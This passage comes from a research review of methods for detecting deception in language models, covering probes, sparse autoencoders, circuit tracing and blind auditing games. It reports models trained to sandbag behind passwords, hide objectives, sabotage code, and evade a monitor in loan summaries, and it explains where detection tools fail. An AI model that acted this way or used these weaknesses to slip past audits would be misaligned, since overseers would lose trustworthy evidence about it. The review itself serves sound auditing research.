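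| Sparse autoencoder | Correlation between an activation and a kind of text | Missing features and misleading names |
| Steering | Causal effect of a direction on the tested prompts | Strong steering can push the model into abnormal states |
| Natural language autoencoder | Hypothesis about what an activation contains | Invents details and costs a lot to run |
| Activation oracle | Correlation, in the form of an answer to a chosen question | Guesses confidently, or answers from reconstructed text |
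| Jacobian lens | Average causal effect on what the model is disposed to say | Misses content that the model uses but is not poised to put into words |
| Circuit tracing | Estimated causal path to one response | Approximate, and specific to one prompt |
| Before-and-after comparison | Difference in activations that training produced | Cannot reveal a flaw that both versions share |

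## Whether a reading means what its label says

A deception probe is named after its training labels, while a sparse autoencoder's features are usually named by another language model. Either name can be wrong because the probe or feature responds to something that merely accompanies deception. A harder problem is that the model may contain no single thing that corresponds to the word "deception".

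### Is there a deception state to find?

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* distinguishes two ways of describing a system. An intentional description attributes beliefs and desires to the system and predicts its behaviour from them, while an algorithmic description gives the steps of its computation. Strategic deception belongs to the intentional level, because a deceiver acts on beliefs about what somebody else believes. Features and circuits belong to the algorithmic level, so inferring deception from a feature requires translating between the two. The essay argues that researchers have worked hard on the algorithms but have done very little on this translation.

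Translating an internal variable into an intentional state is easy when the two match one to one, which the essay calls a simple correspondence. Its example is refusal, which a direction in some models' activations reliably triggers. But deception might be made up of several simpler states, or a model might represent the same thing differently depending on how someone phrases the question. There might also be no representation to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves can "know" that one move beats another, but that knowledge comes from the search as a whole and isn't stored in any single variable.

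If deception is made up of several parts, researchers could look for each one. The essay lists a model of the world, a model of oneself, a model of the user, the pursuit of long-term goals and the ability to hide reasoning. This is a sensible research plan, but it makes labels harder to interpret because most of these parts are harmless on their own. A good tutor, for example, also keeps track of what a pupil wrongly believes.

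A fair objection is that a supervised probe does not need a theory of how deception works, only examples of deceptive and honest behaviour. If some direction also separates the two on new cases, the translation problem has been solved in practice, and the difficulty lies in the examples instead.

### The shortage of trustworthy examples

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to evaluate such a detector. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. They set aside flattery and similar faults, which developers can measure from outputs and train away. A detector would matter most for strategic deception because a strategic deceiver might subvert those measurements.

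The first difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens doors. To find out, one would watch what the dog does when the owner is obviously sceptical. Language models raise the same question. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned the concealment, or it may have acquired a habit of writing more harshly about some people, and we cannot tell which from the summaries.

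Role-play can also make it unclear whether a reply labeled deceptive really is. Researchers have found it hard to make a helpful assistant deceive anyone, so they often put it in a story. One prompt in the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a secure facility has had a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it included stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK would count this reply as dishonest, but the model may have been playing a liar without intending to deceive anyone, in which case a detector of deceptive intent would be right not to flag it.

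Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether such prompts resembled ones they would see in deployment. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a control set of real system prompts. When asked to guess the job of a MASK prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered with an AI safety researcher or an engineer. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because asking about realism may produce doubts that were absent when the model answered the prompts.

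A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling a model to stop role-playing almost always got it to give its real identity again. Gemini may therefore have sincerely believed that it was Qwen. It may instead have been obeying the system prompt, but the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect.

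These ambiguities affect every score a deception probe gets on such data. If many of the "deceptive" examples are fiction, a probe can score well by detecting fiction. Its failure to flag a model would then be very weak evidence that the model wasn't lying in earnest.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find each useful but incomplete. Researchers can label an example as deceptive when the chain of thought states the intention. This works for models that plan in writing, but it labels all unwritten deception as honest and favors probes that respond to words about deceiving. Fine-tuning can install a deceptive habit, or a false belief for the model to lie about, but checking that the belief took hold raises the original question again. When agents work on real tasks, their actions can contradict their words, but even then a habit learned in training can look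 like a plan.

### Would catching lies be enough?

Some researchers propose an easier task than identifying strategy or intention, which is to detect statements that the model itself believes to be false. They argue that a model's belief in a fact can be read from its activations and that strategic deception requires lying, so if a detector that catches every lie finds none, it has ruled out strategic deception. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly defines lie detection as classifying whether a statement is a lie for the model in question.

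One advantage of the proposal is that researchers can get models to say false things far more easily than they can get them to scheme. Another is that they can question a model after a suspicious act and apply the detector to its answers. A direct question such as "Did you change the log?" leaves less room for evasion than the original behaviour did. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants rated this kind of interrogation among the most informative tests of lie detectors.

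The first premise is plausible for static facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. It is much less certain for the beliefs that matter in an audit, such as that a safeguard is adequate or that a program has no security flaw. A model may form these beliefs only when it needs them, and may never reach a definite view.

The second premise is false because a model can mislead without telling a lie for a detector to find. It can choose which true facts to mention, and the loan summaries could have misled readers this way without a single false sentence. It can also say whatever the listener wants to hear without tracking whether it is true.

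It can also be hard to label which statements are lies. A model fine-tuned to give a wrong answer when it sees a trigger may still represent that answer as false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is unclear, too, how a well-calibrated detector should treat fiction, where a character's honest remark may be false in the real world. Statements that a model represents as false are a better-defined target than deception, and worth detecting for their own sake, but a model could pass a perfect lie detector and still deceive in several ways.

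### Convincing labels from random networks

Even if the target exists inside the model, a tool can attach a persuasive label to the wrong thing. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. When they looked at the sentences from one dataset that activated a neuron most, the neuron seemed to represent one simple concept. When they used another dataset, the same neuron seemed to represent a different concept.

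Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the standard scores for feature labels differ between a trained model and one that has learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with wholly or partly random weights. In one version, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token entering the network, and randomised the rest. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroys the link between tokens and activations.

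A language model explained 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. A language model was then shown passages with marked tokens and asked which marks were correct given the explanation. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. On the largest Pythia model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart in the smallest models.

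This happens because text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves much of it. If a feature fires on the word "Tuesday", the label "Tuesday" is accurate even if the network has learned nothing about weekdays. Heap and colleagues could, however, distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, but in random ones most features remained limited to one or a few tokens. They conclude that autoencoders may well find learned concepts in trained models, but that a high average score for the labels is not evidence that they have.

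Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead of the model. They began with artificial activations, so that they knew the true features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known feature directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder could therefore explain most of the variance and still miss a rare feature, such as a thought about evading oversight.

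They then trained autoencoders on real language models with parts of the autoencoder held at, or close to, random values:

| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing of the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

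The "random" directions were only partly random in the mildest version, which matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability. Each feature's direction could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given concept. A direction made of 0.8 parts of the start and 0.6 parts of the concept satisfies the limit, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its similarity to the concept is 0.6. So this version could still learn a good deal. The comparison does show that the usual scores barely differ between a direction that matches a concept and one that is only partly aligned with it.

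### Several explanations for one behaviour

Circuit tracing looks safer because researchers can test its explanations by intervention. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such explanations are unique, a property they call identifiability. They used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

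A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It might check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it might check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately and output true if either holds. An explanation has to specify which method the network uses and which neurons carry it out.

Méloux and colleagues first tested each possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

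As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Teaching a network several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy networks, and many of the rival explanations probably overlap heavily. But nobody has shown that the problem shrinks in language models, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change the circuit discovered in a language model.

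For many purposes, an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all 45,500 explanations agree on what the network does with each. But an examiner tests only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, and explanations that agree on those can disagree about the rest. The tests then cannot distinguish between the explanations, just as no test can distinguish between the two models in Santos-Grueiro's problem.

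Intervention can even produce a false explanation. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 warning by Makelov and colleagues that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway, one that the model does not normally use. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in normal use, though later layers would respond if it changed. An experimenter takes the activation for a true statement, (1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the component from a false statement, (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1). The model's answer changes because the second number now has a value it never takes in normal use, but the experimenter could conclude that the diagonal carries the model's judgement of truth. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that their method, which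 this criticism concerned, still gave explanations useful for prediction and manipulation. That defence is more relevant to controlling a model than to finding out why it acted.

### Probes, wording and DeepMind's negative results

The accidental cues that probes learn can be as simple as the format of the examples. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, using harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. One of the features that best separated the two sets appeared to respond to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. The sets also differed in details such as whether prompts ended in brackets. A probe trained on this data could have scored well by detecting these differences in format rather than harm.

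After cleaning up the formatting, the team used the task to test whether sparse autoencoders do anything useful that simpler methods do not. The training set had 4,046 prompts. The main test used another 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training set. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an ugly sentence in capital letters. The researchers expected autoencoders to do well here because a probe built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental cues than one that can use every number in the activation.

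Instead, the ordinary linear probe generalized better. On Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC was 1.0 in training and above 0.999 on the new situations. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the team trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance on the unfamiliar prompts dropped by about 0.04 to 0.05. The reconstructions had evidently lost some information about harmful intent.

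Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion using many more datasets. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. The autoencoders helped expose faults in the data, as in the DeepMind project, but simple methods could do that too.

These results contributed to the DeepMind team's change of priorities, though the researchers did not commit to one explanation for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts, or it may be one that the autoencoders failed to learn. In either case, the model's activations contained nearly all the information needed to recognise harmful intent, but an examiner trying to certify the model by looking for one clearly labelled feature would have missed much of it. The linear probe's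 near-perfect score is also less reassuring about deception than it seems, because people can label requests for harmful instructions fairly reliably but have no comparable way to label strategic deception.

### How far to trust written descriptions

Natural language autoencoders avoid the problem of naming features, but they invent details. Training did not reduce these inventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to, because deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

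*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem in the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models. The researchers split each description into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the text that had produced the activation. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported by the text. When the researchers trained their own versions on three models, the combined rate of unsupported claims and writing defects tended to rise as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

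These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because the checker would also penalize a true statement about what the model was privately planning if the text didn't support it. But many of the inventions are plainly wrong. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

The same descriptions are still informative. Using only a description, another language model could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The singer example suggests how this is possible, since every name is wrong but a reader still learns that the sentence is about somebody's real name. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can also bring out knowledge that a model does not report. They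 asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate with descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. Readers can therefore place some trust in a theme that recurs across descriptions, but very little in a specific detail.

The training objective causes part of the problem. The autoencoders in Lek and colleagues' analysis rescale activations to length 1. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the smallest average squared error the reconstructor can achieve is 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the error is 2. If the activation points left, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average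 to zero, so the error is still 2 and the description earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. "Horizontal" then helps, because the reconstructor can disregard the vertical part of the noisy signal. On all three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of invented claims. However, Flow-NLA still rewards text for predicting activations, whether or not the text is true.

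Bazzani and Mossing rewarded truth more directly. For the last 50 training steps, a judge model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could refute. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but the descriptions reflected artificially injected concepts less well. When the researchers did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A judge can only check claims about the text, and nobody knows whether claims about motives also become more accurate.

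Another of their tests comes closer to testing motives. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with the square on a wrong option. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the misleading square and ran it again to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to decide from the description alone whether the square had caused the mistake. Performance improved early in training, but neither longer training nor the improved methods raised it further. The researchers suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, this is a serious problem for detecting deception, because strategic deception differs from a reflex in what the model would have done if its listener had believed something else.

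### What each check rules out

Researchers can guard against most of these errors, but each check covers only some of them. The easiest check is a random baseline. Researchers repeat the whole procedure on a model with scrambled weights, and again with parts of the tool randomised, to see how much of the score remains. This rules out readings that score well only because of the structure of the text or the flexibility of the tool. It cannot establish that the rest of the score reflects deception, since a trained model also learns about fiction, politeness and exams, any of which could account for it.

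Testing a probe in held-out situations can show whether it relies on cues that happened to distinguish the original examples. The new cases should separate the likely cues from the property the probe is meant to detect, as DeepMind's harmless but ugly prompts did. For a deception probe, they would include honest characters in dramatic stories and dishonest statements in dull office prose. The test will miss a cue that matches the label in both the original and new cases, so the result depends on how well the examiner has guessed what else the probe might have learned.

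Causal intervention rules out activity that accompanies a behaviour without contributing to it. The dormant-pathway example shows why the examiner should also check that the altered activation resembles ones that occur in normal use. Even a successful intervention can be consistent with more than one explanation of what the component does, since both of the XOR algorithms passed this kind of test perfectly.

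Agreement between methods helps if they would fail for different reasons. Méloux and colleagues recommend validating an explanation against several complementary criteria, partly because no single criterion had picked out a unique explanation. A linear probe and a written description can agree just because both are responding to the word "secret" in the prompt. Agreement would be more persuasive if a probe trained on one kind of lie fired at the same moment that suppressing an independently discovered feature made the model tell the truth.

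All these checks leave the examiner free to choose an explanation after seeing the results, and with thousands available, one will usually fit. Stating a prediction before running the test removes that freedom. For example, the examiner might predict that suppressing a feature will stop the model from falsifying test results when it believes nobody will look, without changing its other behaviour. The prediction should also be more accurate than one made by someone who has read only the transcript. This is a demanding standard. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, gave no advantage over the transcript in predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

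None of these checks supplies the missing examples of strategic deception. If the labels mark role-play, a probe can pass every check and still be detecting role-play rather than strategic deception. The highest-rated proposal at FAR.AI's workshop was to have one team train a model to carry out a hidden deceptive task and another team, which may question the model, try to catch it. The first team can supply the labels because it created the deception. Its records show what the model learned to do, but not whether the model does it strategically or by reflex.

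## What blind tests on models with planted flaws show

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it. Participants in FAR.AI's workshop favoured this arrangement. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, the game can show how often investigators find a flaw that is really there, which an audit of an ordinary model cannot do.

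### The rules of an auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) wrote unusually careful rules for such a game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides a capability during a test so that it seems weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. A red team prepared five models, some of them sandbaggers, and chose the tests. A blue team had a fixed number of working hours to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, and a referee had to judge its evidence clear.

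The exercise included benign models because a blue team could otherwise win by accusing every model. The red team could also give models odd but harmless habits, so that the blue team couldn't win just by detecting fine-tuning. Other rules helped ensure that models were correctly labelled as sandbaggers or benign. Every sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a secret password, which proved that it had the ability it was hiding. No benign model could score more than 5 points below the model it came from.

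The result also depends on what the blue team can access. It may get only a chat window, or it may also get the weights, activations or training data. Taylor and colleagues let the red team train its models to beat black-box detection but not white-box detectors. This represents a developer who keeps internal tests out of training, but it makes the test easier for white-box methods than a determined adversary would.

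Suppose a blue team with access to activations finds the flaw. The activations may have contributed nothing, because the team could also talk to the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder, and they express it as a bound. Let D be the prompts and answers that the investigator has seen, V any explanation the model gives, and W the output of a white-box tool. The investigator must predict the model's decision Y on a new input X. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, then

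0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the information about Y, in nats, that the tool adds for someone who already has D, V and X. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the model would say if asked adds no information. A fair trial therefore compares investigators who have the tool with investigators who have the same prompts and answers but no tool.

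The zero on the left holds only for an ideal investigator, who can ignore a useless tool. Real investigators sometimes do worse with one.

### A hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models used in training, including by exploiting their supposed faults, and then to conceal this objective. The objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Three of the four teams that investigated had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find it.

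The winning teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so we can't tell how much each contributed to their success, although people often read this result as a victory for interpretability. The game also had only four teams and one model, and it can't be repeated with anyone who knows the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) avoids the last problem by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times. A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. When an outer loop ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to success. The researchers had used this same game to develop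 the agent, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

In 2026, Anthropic ran the game again without giving the auditing agent the training data. This test is more realistic, because a real flaw may come from very rare data or from no particular data. The earlier interpretability tools had worked by leading the auditor back to the training data. Without that data, the auditor won less than 3% of the time, compared with 12 to 15% when it used natural language autoencoders. The researchers had trained these autoencoders on generic text, so the autoencoders could not have learned the objective from the model's training data. This is one of the clearest measured gains from reading activations, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and the test covered only one model.

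### Open sabotage and hidden underperformance

Black-box auditing can work well when a model does not hide its flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three saboteurs, which deleted data or broke code when doing Anthropic's internal work, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to judge the five models from the results. He classified all five correctly and gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company.

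On its own, the agent would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations from the other two, but these were lost in the overall summary and average scores. The benign models were also more erratic than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. Compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three would have stood out without human help. The share of flawed models that an audit flags can therefore depend on which sound models the researchers choose for comparison.

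The sandbagging game was much harder. Its red team trained two copies of Llama-3.3-70B to imitate a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, unless the prompt contained a password. One copy, Cedar, underperformed on most tests. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its password was a change in how the prompt indented the list of tools. Among the benign models, Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing.

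In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it also put more than 90% probability on sandbagging in all three benign models, and its report called Cedar, the other sandbagging model, "the only model that should be deployed". The team misjudged Yew even though it had Llama-3.1-8B itself as a trusted reference. It had expected Yew to be more capable than the reference and grew suspicious when Yew was not. The team probably exaggerated its stated probabilities, since the rules rewarded confidence, but it also ranked the models wrongly.

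The probes had in fact picked up something. The team had trained them on activations from prompts that told the model to play an honest or a dishonest character. On Cedar, deception scores were high across many tests, and analysis after the game found that they were higher without the password than with it. The team did not rely on this evidence because it could not tell what the probes were measuring:

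- Baobab's double negatives also set off the probes, as the red team had planned.
- The scores on Oak did not rise when the blue team told it to sandbag, so the team rightly discarded them.
- Maple looked suspicious next to a small sample of ordinary chats. The effect vanished later with a larger and more varied sample.
- On noughts and crosses, the probes tended to score Cedar as more deceptive when it played well than when it blundered.

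In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Its main method was to train a model on one correct worked answer and check whether the model's score jumped. Cedar's score did, and the team caught it. The team also cleared Maple. But it ran out of time to try the method on Yew or on Oak's hacking challenges, and it became less suspicious of Oak, so it judged two of the five models correctly. Later analysis found that training on one worked answer would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

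Training on one example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also raised Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points, even though Baobab was not sandbagging. Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it, because a model that isn't sandbagging can also improve after a little training. The method requires permission to change the model's weights, but its evidence comes entirely from the model's behaviour.

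Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten model organisms, five of them simpler ones from a trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates. After the game, they also tried sparse autoencoders and other methods, with some promising results. By then they knew which models had planted flaws, so those results are weak evidence that a blind team would have won with those methods.

### Informative tools that do not help

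Estimating success rates takes many more models and attempts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russian interests, and faking solutions to programming problems. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that describe the model as having it. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it, again in two ways. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

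The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools, and then had to submit ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, running the agent 16 times on each model with each set.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from black-box tools in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the answers. The most successful of these had the target continue raw text without the usual chat format, and it raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%. Without the second model's help, the same technique did no better than chat. None of the white-box tools matched the best black-box ones, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

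These averages combine very different results for different kinds of target. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

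Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence but does not improve the agent's success. They offer three explanations. First, some agents hardly use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Second, some tools distract the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to misconduct that was not part of their training, and the agent spent its budget on false leads. Third, agents can fail to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

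The gap may shrink, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model well behind the best ones available now, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to depend less on how researchers package a tool. But the gap undermines a common way of validating interpretability tools, which is to show that the tool's output contains the answer. People who already know the answer can easily find it in a long list of features, but an investigator has to pick it out without knowing what it is.

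White-box tools did help expose some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when specific legislation came up. Chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8 and activation oracles in 14. Two of the black-box tools exposed it in 15, so here too the behaviour could be found without access to the model's internals. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped expose this, but making the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

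The success rates in *AuditBench* are hard to carry over to a real audit for two reasons. First, investigators get ten guesses, which is generous. Second, all 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure the false-positive rate, the share of sound models that an investigator would wrongly accuse. False positives made the blue team fail in the sandbagging game. The budgets for the tools being compared are also not strictly equal, because the second model's prompts do not count towards the 25,000 tokens.

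### When access to internals adds something

*Pando* controls the budget more tightly. Zhong and colleagues invented random decision rules, such as "yes if oversight is low and logging is off", and trained small models (Gemma-2-2B) to follow them. Each input had ten named fields, and each rule used between one and four of them. Some models learned to give their true rule as the reason for a decision, some learned to give a false rule that shared no fields with the true one, and the rest learned only to answer yes or no. The researchers trained 20 models for each combination of rule size, explanation type and one of three scenarios, for a total of 720.

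For each model, an investigator saw the same ten inputs with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, with or without the output of one extra tool, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the remaining 90 inputs. The table gives the share of those 90 decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
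| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the explanations were faithful, asking the model did at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were absent or misleading, two white-box methods, gradients and relevance patching, helped by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The gradient method measures how strongly each input field pushes the model's output towards yes or no, and relevance patching is a more elaborate method of the same kind. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

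So white-box access helped where an auditor would most want it to, with models that explain their behavior falsely or not at all. The gain was larger with three examples instead of ten, when relevance patching led by about 10 points in both conditions.

Another of *Pando*'s baselines casts some doubt on this advantage. A simple program searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. Without access to internals, it scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, almost level with relevance patching in the second case. The program had an unfair advantage because it searched only decision trees, and the rule was one. Still, its score suggests that part of the white-box gain made up for the investigator's incomplete use of the ten examples.

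Zhong and colleagues also asked why only the gradient methods worked. Because they knew each model's true rule, they could measure how much of the variation in a tool's importance scores for the fields depended on whether a field was part of the rule. For relevance patching, this accounted for more than half of the variation. For the logit lens, it accounted for about 2%, while 47% depended on which field it was. This is again the difference between correlation and cause: the logit lens scores mostly reflected what the input was about, whereas an investigator needs to know what the model did with it.

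Even the successful tools helped only partly. When rules used four fields, relevance patching made the investigator much better at naming the right fields. But the investigator's predictions were correct only 61% of the time, compared with 57% without the tool, because it still had to work out the thresholds and how the fields combined. An AI agent assigned to improve the method tried 78 variants over about 25 hours and gained another 1 or 2 points. The models were tiny, with explicit rules and labelled fields, and Zhong and colleagues take the weak results as a sign that real audits will be at least as difficult.

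### How the choice of model organism changes a tool's score

*Pando* set in advance how honest each explanation would be. In ordinary model organisms, that honesty varies without being planned, and it has a large effect on who finds the flaw. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to make biased medical decisions, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on the final answers, not on the written reasoning. An auditing agent then investigated 163 of these models, three times each. It had 15 turns, and using a white-box tool took two of them, so that gathering internal evidence left fewer turns for other work.

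For each model, the researchers measured how often its chain of thought openly used the bias when it gave a biased answer. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of a black-box audit. Some of the correlation may come from differences between the three biases, since the agent found the racial bias far more easily than the age bias. Still, in a benchmark, black-box auditing will do well on a model organism that writes out its flaw, leaving a white-box tool little to add, while the same tool can look indispensable if training happens to stop the model from writing the flaw out. In this study, all three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias.

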